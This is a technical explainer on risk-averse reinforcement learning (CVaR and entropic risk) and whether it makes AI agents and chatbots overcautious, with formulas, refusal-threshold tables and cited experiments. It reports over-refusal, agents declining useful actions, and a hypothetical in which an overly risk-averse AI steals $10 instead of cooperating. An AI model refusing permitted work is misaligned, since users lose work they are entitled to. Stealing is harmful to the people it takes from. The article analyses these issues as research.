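# Does risk-averse training make AI agents overcautious?

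## Risk-averse training and what counts as too much caution

Risk-averse training is a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that counts an agent's bad outcomes more heavily than its good ones. Instead of aiming for the highest average result, as ordinary training does, it aims for a high score on a measure that falls when the worst attempts get worse, even if the average stays the same. Researchers have proposed it for driving, robotic surgery and finance, and more recently for chatbots, where a rare harmful answer can do serious damage. A common criticism is that it produces agents that refuse, stand still or never learn to succeed.

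Risk-averse training can make agents overcautious for two different reasons. The first is the designer's choice of objective. A risk-averse objective rewards some caution, and at strict settings the policy that scores best can be to do nothing. The second is that training can fail. One widely used method trains only on the agent's worst attempts, and on some tasks the agent never learns the strategies that work. It then does badly even on the risk-averse objective it was trained to maximise. Neither outcome is inevitable. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a model with risk-averse training earned a higher average reward on the least favourable prompts than any of the baselines. Whether such training makes an agent overcautious therefore depends on the risk measure, how strictly the designer sets it, how well the training works, and what one means by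 "overcautious".

### How ordinary training works

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the total reward from one attempt at the task. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. This makes the training risk-neutral, because a policy that always earns 50 counts as equally good as one that earns 0 or 100 with equal chance.

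Many methods pursue that goal by policy gradient. REINFORCE, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as one of the earliest, works in rounds. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm records the return of each. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions from high-return attempts become more likely and actions from low-return attempts less likely. For a batch of N attempts with returns R₁ to R_N, the direction of the adjustment is

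(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the change of parameters that would make that action more probable. The return acts as the weight on each attempt. An attempt with no weight teaches the agent nothing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which rates responses. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model rates them, and reinforcement learning makes the well-rated ones more likely. Each response is an "attempt", and its return is its rating, usually minus a penalty for drifting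 from the model's starting point. Lambert calls the rating at best a proxy for the true goal, so a response in the worst-rated few per cent is not necessarily harmful.

### Two scores for a gamble

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number. Conditional value at risk and entropic risk are the two most relevant here.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) starts from a quantile. The α-quantile of a return R is the smallest value that R stays at or below with probability at least α:

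q_α(R) = min{x : P(R ≤ x) ≥ α}

With α = 0.05, the quantile marks off the worst twentieth of attempts, and CVaR is the average return within that twentieth. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as E[R | R ≤ q_α(R)], which is right when returns vary continuously. A version that also handles gambles with a few distinct outcomes appears in the work of Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*:

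CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_β(R) dβ

CVaR at level α is the average over the worst outcomes that together make up a fraction α of the probability. When α = 1, this includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the mean.

An even chance of $100 or nothing pays $50 on average. The worst half of the outcomes are all $0, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is $0. At α = 0.75, two thirds of the worst 75% of outcomes are $0 and one third are $100, so CVaR is about $33. (The simpler formula would give $50, because the 0.75-quantile is $100 and no outcome lies above it.) At any α of 0.5 or less, the size of the prize doesn't affect the score, which would still be $0 if the prize were a million dollars. A strict enough level can therefore make refusal the best policy.

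The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR runs N attempts and trains the agent on only the αN with the lowest returns. Because the method discards good attempts, the agent can fail to learn from them, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success".

Entropic risk uses every outcome but weights the bad ones more:

ρ_λ(R) = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λR)]

The coefficient λ sets how cautious the agent is. For the same coin flip at λ = 0.01 per dollar, exp(−λR) is 0.368 if the agent wins the $100 and 1 if it wins nothing. The average is 0.684. Taking its natural logarithm, −0.380, and multiplying by −100 gives a score of about $38. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) trace the use of this score in sequential decisions to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. For small λ, they approximate the score as the mean minus λ/2 times the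 variance. The coin flip has a variance of 2,500, so the approximation gives $37.50.

| Risk measure | Setting | Value of an even chance of $100 or $0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α = 1 (the mean) | $50 |
| CVaR | α = 0.75 | $33.33 |
| CVaR | α = 0.5 or less | $0 |
| Entropic risk | λ = 0.001 | $48.75 |
| Entropic risk | λ = 0.01 | $37.99 |
| Entropic risk | λ = 0.1 | $6.93 |

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes how the entropic score approaches the mean as λ approaches 0, and the worst possible outcome as λ grows without limit. But whether a given λ is mild or severe depends on the stakes. At λ = 0.01, a coin flip for $1 is worth 49.9 cents, almost its average, while a coin flip for $10,000 is worth only $69. With CVaR, by contrast, multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies the score by ten.

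### Entropic risk and the CARA agent

The $38 has a second meaning. Economists call the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as a gamble its certainty equivalent. Suppose the agent has the utility function u(x) = −exp(−λx) and maximises expected utility. Its certainty equivalent c for a gamble X must satisfy

−exp(−λc) = E[−exp(−λX)]

Cancelling the minus signs, taking logarithms and dividing by −λ gives c = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)], which is the entropic risk score. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) derive the score this way in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* and note that it never exceeds the mean for a risk-averse agent.

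An agent with this utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The standard measure of absolute risk aversion, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″(x)/u′(x), equals λ for every x. The agent's wealth therefore doesn't affect its choices. An extra $1,000 that the agent receives whatever it chooses raises the certainty equivalent of every option by exactly $1,000, so the ranking stays the same. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent with λ = 0.01 prefers the coin flip to a sure $37 but prefers a sure $39 to the flip. It also prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Risk aversion in this sense is a matter of degree, and an agent that turned down every gamble would not be a faithful CARA agent.

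### Why train this way at all

A policy can have a good average score and still fail badly on rare occasions. Suppose one policy earns 10 points in 99 attempts out of 100 and loses 500 in the other, for an average of 4.9. Risk-neutral training favors it over a policy that earns 4 points every time. CVaR at α = 0.05 averages only the worst 5% of attempts, so it favors the second policy. The first policy's worst five attempts in a hundred are the 500-point loss and four scores of 10, which average −92, while the second policy still scores 4.

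Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same case about chatbots in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. A limit on a model's expected harmfulness lets very safe responses offset harmful ones, so the model can meet the limit and still occasionally produce a severely harmful response. They single out medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management as areas where even a small chance of such a response may be unacceptable.

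Risk-averse training deliberately gives up some average return to limit the worst losses. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a small navigation task, the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of attempts, a guard charges a toll that varies around an average of 32 points. A crossing therefore loses 6.4 points to tolls on average, and the short route still has the best average return. But the distribution they specify implies that the toll averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of crossings, so the long route has the better CVaR. An agent trained to maximize CVaR is working as intended when it takes the long route, even though it earns less on average.

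A low average return therefore cannot by itself show that an agent is too cautious. Greenberg and colleagues make this explicit in their experiments, where they compare against risk-neutral training only to show the trade-off between the mean and CVaR. Judging whether an agent is too cautious requires some further standard.

### Three standards for "overcautious"

The clearest standard for too much caution is the agent's own objective. If the agent could have learned a policy that scores higher on the same risk measure at the same risk level, its extra caution is a failure of learning. Greenberg and colleagues report an example from their Driving Game, in which a car must follow an erratic leader as closely as it can for 30 seconds without a collision. They trained for CVaR at α = 0.01. The standard CVaR method produced a driver that hung too far back, and its CVaR was worse than that of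 a risk-neutral driver that occasionally crashed. A modified method aimed at the same measure avoided the crashes and improved CVaR by 28% relative to both, which shows that the first driver was too cautious by its own objective.

Something similar can happen with a target written in plain language. Dhoot and colleagues trained four language models towards CARA with λ = 0.01 and then offered them gambles near the point of indifference. The model built on Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open-weight models, was over-cautious on every one of these gambles. Under this target, the $100 coin flip is worth about $38, so an agent that accepts a sure $30 instead loses about $8 in value.

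An agent can also optimise its objective perfectly and still be more cautious than its designer wanted, because the designer chose the wrong risk measure or level of risk aversion. The caution that this choice calls for is *caution by specification*, and it becomes overcaution when it exceeds what the designer had in mind. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems risk-averse about money and other resources, includes an example in which too much risk aversion leads to worse behaviour. An AI can cooperate with people for a 51% chance of $394, or it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. When its level of risk aversion, λ, is 0.01, it cooperates, as its designers hoped. Under the CARA formula, its preference flips at a λ of roughly 0.07. Above that, the AI steals the $10 because it is too risk-averse, even though it has made no error in learning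 or planning.

A reward model can be trained to distinguish risk aversion from excessive risk aversion. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tuned a reward model to rate risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively risk-averse reasoning. It ranked pairs with 99.6% accuracy. This result only covers rating text, and an agent could still act with too much or too little caution.

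The remaining standard is what matters to the user, namely work lost and harm avoided. When a chatbot declines harmless requests it could have fulfilled, which is known as over-refusal, the chatbot's risk score may not reflect the work the user loses. Liu and colleagues argue that no single α is likely to suit every application. Heavy caution that makes sense for medical advice can needlessly reduce helpfulness or variety in casual conversation and creative writing, so the same model could be about right for one user and too cautious for another. Neither CVaR nor entropic risk specifies how many refused requests are worth one prevented injury, so someone has to decide that separately.

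### What would make the effect systematic

Showing that risk-averse training generally makes agents overcautious would require more than a few examples. The effect should recur across different tasks and training methods, and it should grow as α shrinks or λ rises.

The second condition needs care because even an agent that learns flawlessly would be expected to accept fewer gambles as the setting gets stricter. A smaller α or larger λ can only lower the value of a given gamble. To show a growing failure to learn, an experimenter has to measure the gap between the agent's risk score and the best score available at the same setting. Few claims about timid agents include this measurement, since the best available score is often unknown. The usual substitute is the score of the best policy that any rival method has found.

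The most familiar failure does not seem to recur consistently across tasks. Luo and colleagues ran the standard CVaR policy gradient on three simulated control tasks, all at α = 0.2. It learned a sensible risk-averse policy for balancing a pendulum. On HalfCheetah and Ant, which involve simulated running bodies, the agent ended up near where it started. The same method also failed in a maze at α = 0.1. So the risk level alone does not determine whether the method fails, and the task matters a lot.

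Even the two running tasks don't isolate the effect of risk aversion. Luo and colleagues trained the risk-neutral agent there with a stronger algorithm, because plain policy gradient performs poorly on complex tasks, but they kept the basic algorithm for the CVaR agent. That algorithm may therefore explain some of the CVaR agent's failure to move. A fairer test would change only α and keep the algorithm, the task and the amount of training fixed.

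## How much refusal and inaction the objective asks for

Some caution would remain even if training worked perfectly. To see how much, suppose an agent knows the exact probabilities and makes only one decision. If it acts, it gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. If it declines, it scores 0. The agent's refusal threshold is the highest p at which acting scores at least as well as declining. This threshold follows from the objectives' definitions by a few lines of algebra.

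### The refusal threshold

A risk-neutral agent acts when its average return, (1 − p)G − pL, is at least 0, which means

p ≤ G/(G + L)

Under CVaR, only the worst fraction α of outcomes counts. If p is α or more, that fraction consists entirely of losses, so acting scores −L and the agent declines. If p is smaller, the fraction contains all the losses, and successes fill the remaining α − p. The score is then [(α − p)G − pL]/α, which is at least 0 when

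p ≤ αG/(G + L)

CVaR therefore multiplies the tolerated failure rate by exactly α, whatever the sizes of G and L.

The entropic score is at least 0 when the average of exp(−λR) is at most 1. For this gamble the condition is (1 − p)e^(−λG) + pe^(λL) ≤ 1, or

p ≤ (1 − e^(−λG))/(e^(λL) − e^(−λG))

In one exam that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes for language models, a correct answer earns 1 point (G = 1), a mistake loses 9 (L = 9) and "I don't know" scores 0. A risk-neutral model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

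| Objective | Highest acceptable chance of failure | Penalty that would make a risk-neutral agent equally cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10% | 9 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 5% | 19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1% | 99 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.1 | 6.1% | 15.3 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 1 | 0.008% | about 12,800 |

The last column restates each setting in plainer terms. On this one decision, an agent with CVaR at α = 0.1 behaves like a risk-neutral agent that loses 99 points for a mistake instead of 9. A designer can therefore get the same caution by raising the penalty, without using a risk measure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which tested 11 frontier models, includes a prompt in which a model loses 100 points for a wrong answer. Under that rule, even a risk-neutral model should not answer unless it is about 99% sure.

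### What moves the threshold

Risk aversion can make refusal the better choice only if acting can turn out worse than declining. When L is 0, it can't, so none of these objectives scores acting lower than declining (under CVaR the two tie once p reaches α). Most language model benchmarks set L to 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, abstaining is never the best response.

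The size of that loss affects the threshold far more under entropic risk than under CVaR. If L rises from 9 to 99, the risk-neutral threshold falls from 10% to 1%, and the CVaR threshold at α = 0.1 falls from 1% to 0.1%. The entropic threshold at λ = 0.1 falls from 6.1% to about 1 in 209,000, because its formula contains an exponential of L.

A larger prize G raises the chance of failure that a risk-averse agent will accept, but only up to a limit. As G grows without bound, a risk-neutral agent will accept almost any chance of failure, but a CVaR agent will never accept a chance of α or more, for the same reason that it ignored the size of the prize in the $100 gamble. The highest chance that an entropic agent will accept approaches e^(−λL), which is about 41% for L = 9 and λ = 0.1.

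Entropic risk also depends on the units of reward, which are easy to change by accident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses one prompt in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. A paraphrase in the same study awards 1, 0 and 0.75 points for these outcomes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) has a scoring rule that, for the same required confidence of 75%, would award 0.25, −0.75 and 0. Under all three versions, a risk-neutral agent answers when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. A CVaR agent also uses the same threshold for all three, though a stricter one. But an entropic agent with λ = 1 tolerates a 3.2% chance of error under the first version and 16.5% under the other two, because the gaps between their scores are a quarter as large. A developer who rescales rewards to make training more stable would therefore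 change the agent's caution without changing λ.

How often a CVaR agent declines also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose an attempt consists of 100 independent gambles, each with G = 1, L = 9 and a 2% chance of failure. A CVaR agent at α = 0.1 declines a single gamble, since 2% is above its 1% threshold. If it takes all 100, it earns 80 points on average, and even the worst tenth of attempts average about 53, so it prefers taking all of them to taking none. Good and bad luck partly cancel within an attempt, and static CVaR reflects this because it is applied to the attempt's total. Nested risk does not, because it is applied to every step separately. Entropic scores of independent gambles add up, so an entropic agent's threshold is the same for one gamble as for a hundred. A chatbot whose every response counts as a separate attempt is in the same position as the CVaR agent offered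 one gamble.

### When declining has a cost

So far, declining has been free. Often it isn't: a delivery robot that never leaves the depot delivers nothing, and a person who gets no answer from a chatbot may need one. Suppose that declining scores −c, with c between 0 and L. Adding c to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged under all of these objectives, so the problem is the same as before with a gain of G + c and a loss of L − c. The thresholds become

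- risk-neutral: (G + c)/(G + L)
- CVaR: α(G + c)/(G + L)
- entropic risk: (e^(λc) − e^(−λG))/(e^(λL) − e^(−λG))

With G = 1 and L = 9 again:

| Cost of declining | Risk-neutral | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic, λ = 0.1 | Entropic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 6.1% | 0.008% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 12.9% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | 37.8% | 0.67% |
| 8 | 90% | 9% | 84.9% | 36.8% |

In the bottom row, the CVaR agent accepts a certain loss of 8 points rather than take an even chance of winning 1 or losing 9, because the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all −9. Its threshold stays below α until inaction loses as many points as failure. A fixed penalty for idleness may therefore barely change what a CVaR agent does.

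A more realistic model is that declining usually loses nothing but, with probability q, loses the same L as a failed action. If q is below α, declining scores −qL/α under CVaR, and the threshold for acting becomes (αG + qL)/(G + L). With q = 5% and α = 0.1, the threshold rises from a 1% chance of failure to 5.5%. The average loss from declining is only 0.45 points, and a fixed penalty of that size would have raised the threshold to 1.45%. CVaR is much more sensitive to rare large losses from declining than to the average loss, so the threshold depends heavily on whether the reward includes those rare losses.

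### Success above the cut-off adds nothing

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a second way to write CVaR, now called its variational form. They were minimising the losses of investment portfolios. For returns, the formula is

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − R)₊] }

where (η − R)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of η, or 0 if it doesn't. In words: pick a cut-off η, take it as the score, then subtract the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. The α-quantile is a cut-off that gives the highest result. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that searching for the best decision and the best cut-off together gives the same answer as optimising CVaR directly. This is convenient because one doesn't have to work out the quantile first.

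The form gives the same 1% threshold. For the gamble with G = 1, L = 9 and α = 0.1, acting scores 1 − 100p with a cut-off of 1, and declining scores 0 with a cut-off of 0, so acting scores higher only when p is below 1%.

CVaR does not depend on how far results rise above the cut-off. Consider a policy that loses 9 points in 5% of attempts, earns 1 point in 45% and earns 2 points in the remaining 50%. At α = 0.1, the best cut-off is 1, the average shortfall is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4. The score would still be −4 if the attempts that earned 2 points earned 1,000 each instead.

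In a task with many steps, the agent needs to know how far it is from the cut-off. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) calls this the remaining budget, and shows that the agent needs no other information about its past. Once η is fixed, the best policy maximises the average of either the return or η, whichever is smaller. Suppose that such an agent has one decision left, the familiar gamble with G = 1 and L = 9:

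- If it is a point or more below the cut-off, the whole gain counts. It accepts a failure chance of up to 10%, just as a risk-neutral agent would.
- If it is half a point below, only half the gain counts and it accepts up to 5.3%.
- If it is exactly at the cut-off, the gain counts for nothing and it refuses any chance of a loss.
- If it is 9 points or more above, it can't fall below the cut-off and is indifferent between acting and declining.

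An agent whose attempt is going badly can look bold compared with one that is doing well, but it still won't take a bet that lowers its average return.

Under entropic risk, extra success always adds something to the score, and being ahead or behind doesn't change which gambles the agent accepts. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) treats CVaR, entropic risk and a score based on mean and variance as members of one family. Each has the form max over η of { η + E[u(R − η)] }, with a different curve u. For CVaR the curve is flat above 0, while for entropic risk it is u(x) = (1 − e^(−λx))/λ, which keeps rising, though ever more slowly. An agent that maximizes entropic risk also has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so its choices don't depend on its wealth.

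### Planning as if failure were more likely

CVaR can also be read as distrust of one's own probabilities. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow and colleagues showed that a policy's CVaR equals its average return after an adversary has changed the probabilities of the paths through the task. The adversary may raise any path's probability to at most 1/α times its original value, and the probabilities must still sum to 1.

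For the single gamble, the adversary does the most harm by raising the chance of failure from p to p/α. A risk-neutral agent facing that higher chance acts when p/α ≤ G/(G + L), which is the same as the CVaR threshold. At α = 0.1, a CVaR agent therefore treats a 1% chance of failure as if it were 10%.

In a longer task, the limit applies to the whole path. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a budget that the adversary uses up along the way. With α = 0.1, an adversary that doubles the probability of an unlucky first step can multiply the probability of the rest of the path by at most 5. This is much milder than assuming the worst at every step.

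The equivalence is a reason to want this kind of caution. If a designer's estimate of the failure rate could be ten times too low, planning at α = 0.1 protects against that error. It doesn't fully protect against larger errors, because the adversary can't raise any probability more than tenfold. If the true failure rate is twenty times the estimate, the agent may still accept gambles that lose on average.

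The adversary's budget is less reliable for choosing actions. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a small example in which the agent reaches the same situation with the same remaining risk level, 0.5, from starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The best action is different in each case, so a single policy that depends only on the situation and the remaining level can't be optimal for every starting level.

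### Keeping a price on inaction

Because CVaR leaves out outcomes above the cut-off, several policies can share the best possible score, and some of them may be more cautious than necessary. Rigter and colleagues found this in the planning method that Chow and colleagues had proposed. Whenever the agent was on a path to which the adversary had assigned zero probability, the method prepared for the worst outcome that could follow. Rigter and colleagues call this unnecessarily conservative because it did not improve CVaR. The objective did not require this caution, which came from the way the planner broke ties.

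Their remedy is to find the best achievable CVaR first and then, among the policies that achieve it, choose the one with the best average. The agent starts out careful and becomes more aggressive once a bad attempt is no longer possible. In tests on four simulated problems, one of which used real traffic data to model journey times, the method improved the average on all four and kept the optimal CVaR. However, it only removes caution that doesn't improve CVaR. In the single gamble there is no tie to break between 1% and 10%, so the agent still declines.

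Changing that requires giving up some CVaR. One option is to maximise a weighted sum, with weight w on the mean and 1 − w on CVaR. For failure rates below α, the threshold is

p ≤ G / ((G + L)(w + (1 − w)/α))

With G = 1, L = 9 and α = 0.1, equal weights give a threshold of only 1.8%, far below the midpoint between 1% and 10%. To raise it to 5%, the designer has to put about 89% of the weight on the mean. But with any positive weight on the mean, success above the cut-off counts toward the objective again.

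*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh) instead treats CVaR as a constraint. In terms of returns, the agent maximises its mean return while keeping CVaR at or above some floor −B. For the single gamble, this allows a failure rate of up to α(G + B)/(G + L), as long as the average return stays positive. A floor of −4 raises the threshold from 1% to 5%, and a floor of −9 leaves the risk-neutral choice unchanged. Within the limit, every success counts in full, so the agent has a reason to act.

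The paper's algorithm enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how heavily tail risk is penalized. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The algorithm adjusts the cut-off η fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, so that each can settle before the next has moved far.

One can also optimise CVaR subject to a minimum average return. Rockafellar and Uryasev did this in an example, choosing a mix of large American stocks, small-company stocks and government bonds that had to return at least 1.1% a month on average. If doing nothing earns 0, a positive minimum rules out complete inaction.

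Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, used a constraint to train a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They kept helpfulness as the goal and required harmfulness scores to improve on those of the starting model, with a choice of how heavily to weight the worst responses. They compared the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits only the average harmfulness:

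| Training | Responses judged safe | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | Lower |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Constraint with CVaR weights | 97% | Lower |
| Constraint with exponential weights | 96% | Comparable |

The exponential weights also emphasise the worst responses but leave some weight on all the others. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version improved the worst responses but had higher average harmfulness, as expected from a measure that ignores everything outside the tail. The safety figures come from the same harmfulness model used in training, so they may make all the trained models look safer than they are. Still, caution had a drawback when the weights were as extreme as CVaR's, even with helpfulness kept as the goal.

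### Is this caution a mistake?

A defender of risk-averse training would say that none of this is overcaution. Setting α = 0.1 means that only the worst tenth of outcomes counts, so an agent that turns down a 1-point gain because it carries a 2% chance of losing 9 points is following its objective. That objective may be a good one if mistakes are irreversible or the failure rate is little more than a guess.

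A critic would reply that designers rarely know what they are asking for when they choose α. It sets which outcomes count, but together with G, L and what is lost by declining, it also determines how many useful actions the agent gives up. The literature partly supports this. Rigter and colleagues note that it can be hard to choose a limit on CVaR that is achievable and also produces the desired degree of caution. Liu and colleagues warn that α affects training nonlinearly, especially when it is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes even the simpler task of setting a penalty that reflects real harm as impractical, because the right penalty differs by problem, application and user group.

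The critic's argument is stronger where α is just a conventional round number. The defender's case depends on the designer having intended the threshold that α implies, which is easy to check for a single decision. The designer can start from the highest acceptable failure rate, p*, and calculate α = p*(G + L)/G. If the designer would accept a 5% failure rate with G = 1 and L = 9, the right level is α = 0.5, and α = 0.1 is five times too strict. But this calculation requires G and L on the scale of the actual reward, and a reward model learned from people's preferences doesn't provide them in any obvious unit. The formula also doesn't apply to tasks with many decisions.

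*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, which would at least make the choice of threshold visible. Training with a fixed penalty hides that choice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each penalty builds a single confidence threshold into the model.

Researchers can also measure the threshold a finished model uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this for Google's Gemma 27B, which had no instructions about how confident it needed to be. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. If that confidence is accurate, an answer at this threshold had a 61% chance of being wrong. A risk-neutral agent would use the same threshold if a mistake lost only about 0.63 times what a correct answer gained. Taking the same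 measurement before and after risk-averse training would show how far the threshold had moved and whether it matched the value the formula gives.

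## Judging risk at every step and changing plans midway

Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and an agent usually plans them backwards, using a method called dynamic programming. It works out the best last decision in each situation, records what that situation is then worth, and uses those values to choose the decision before it. This works for a risk-neutral agent because the overall average is an average of the averages in each branch. The CVaR of a whole attempt doesn't break down this way, so an agent that plans with static CVaR can reach a decision and find that the action in its plan no longer looks best.

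### Two plans that come apart

Two small tasks, both with α = 0.5, show how this happens. In the "missed prize" task, half the time the agent earns 10 and the task ends. Otherwise, it chooses between 0 and an even gamble on +4 or −2. In the "escaped loss" task, a quarter of the time the agent loses 10 and the task ends. Otherwise, it chooses between 0 and a gamble with a 65% chance of +6 and a 35% chance of −2.

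| Task and moment of judgement | CVaR if it takes 0 | CVaR if it gambles | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed prize, from the start | 0 | 1 | Gamble |
| Missed prize, at the choice | 0 | −2 | Refuse |
| Escaped loss, from the start | −5 | −6 | Refuse |
| Escaped loss, at the choice | 0 | 0.4 | Gamble |

The reversals come from how many of the choice's possible outcomes fall in the worst half of attempts. In the missed prize task, the worst half is exactly the attempts where the agent gets no prize and has to choose. When the agent evaluates the gamble at the start, all of the gamble's outcomes therefore count, and they average +1. When it reaches the choice and applies α = 0.5 again, it counts only the worse half of the gamble, which averages −2.

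In the escaped loss task, the attempts that lose 10 make up half of the tail. The other half, a quarter of all attempts, must come from the three quarters in which the agent chooses, so only the worst third of the gamble counts, and every outcome in that third is −2. When the agent makes the choice, however, it considers the worst half of the gamble, which includes some wins.

So following the starting plan means choosing as if α were 1 after bad luck and 1/3 after good luck. An agent that uses 0.5 each time is too timid in one task and too bold in the other, judged by the CVaR of the whole attempt. Time inconsistency can push an agent either way, so it can't by itself support the claim that risk-averse training makes agents overcautious.

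### Keeping to the first plan

One response is to make the agent carry out the plan that was best at the start. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott showed how to do this with ordinary planning. They used the variational form of CVaR, with its cut-off η. In terms of returns, the method goes as follows:

1. Fix a cut-off η.
2. Let the agent see, alongside its situation, how much it still needs to earn to reach η.
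3. Penalise it at the end by the remaining shortfall, and plan backwards to minimise the average penalty.
4. Repeat for other values of η and keep the one that gives the best CVaR.

Once the cut-off η is fixed, the third step is a risk-neutral problem, so dynamic programming can solve it. In the missed prize task, a cut-off of 4 is among the best. After missing the prize, the agent is 4 points short of the cut-off, so all of the possible gain counts and it gambles. In the escaped loss task, the best cut-off is 0. After escaping the loss, the agent has nothing left to make up, so it refuses the gamble.

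Bäuerle and Ott also note that the inconsistency depends on what the agent holds fixed. An agent that fixes α and recalculates may abandon its plan, but if it instead fixes the cut-off and keeps subtracting what it has earned, the rest of the plan stays optimal for the updated target.

Their numerical example shows how much caution static CVaR calls for when the agent plans correctly. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. Before each game she may bet any whole number of units up to all she has, and a win pays as much as she bet. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policy at twelve risk levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. Five of those levels, restated in terms of α, give these scores for her final capital:

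| α | Best policy | Never betting | Betting everything each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.91 | 5 | 36.91 |
| 0.508 | 12.31 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.339 | 8.19 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.080 | 5.36 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 5.00 | 5 | 5-unit stake lost: 0 |

Placing no bets is optimal at α = 0.025. At α = 0.08, the best policy still places some bets, even though a single game with a 20% chance of losing would look far too risky at that level. Over five games, wins can make up for losses, and the policy can adjust later bets based on earlier results.

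The drawback is the extra computation needed to solve the whole task again for each candidate cut-off. Bäuerle and Ott note that the function to be searched is generally not convex, so it can have several local optima. The agent also gets no feedback until the end of the attempt.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, trace another problem to the same construction. If a learner starts from ordinary bounded value estimates, the method can only settle on an estimate of 0 for every situation, which gives no reason to prefer any action. They instead reward the agent at each step by the amount it has reduced its shortfall. If it is 10 points short and gains 4, it receives a reward of 4 immediately. Once it has passed the cut-off, further gains earn no reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged, and one run of their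 algorithm covers every starting risk level. Bad behaviour caused by the missing feedback therefore comes from the older formulation and isn't inherent to static CVaR.

### Programs that track a risk level

Another way to keep to the first plan is to track α itself. The agent would start the missed prize task at 0.5 and switch to 1 when it misses the prize. In the escaped loss task, it would switch to 1/3. This is attractive because α always lies between 0 and 1, while accumulated reward may range much more widely. Chow and colleagues proposed such a program in 2015, using the adversary that shifts probability towards bad paths, and many later methods built on it.

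Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the program can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the range of α. Their counterexample has one decision and α = 0.5. Half the time the agent receives 10. Otherwise it chooses between 0 and a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of winning 100. Refusing the gamble gives a CVaR of 0 and taking it gives −14, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the program computes 4.

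The program gets the order of moves wrong. In reality, the agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then chooses the probabilities that hurt that policy most. The program instead lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has fixed the probabilities. In this example, the adversary sets the chance of reaching the decision at 60%. At the corresponding risk level, the gamble and the refusal both score 0, so the program can pick either. If it picks the gamble, the agent ends up with −14, while its planner calculates 4.

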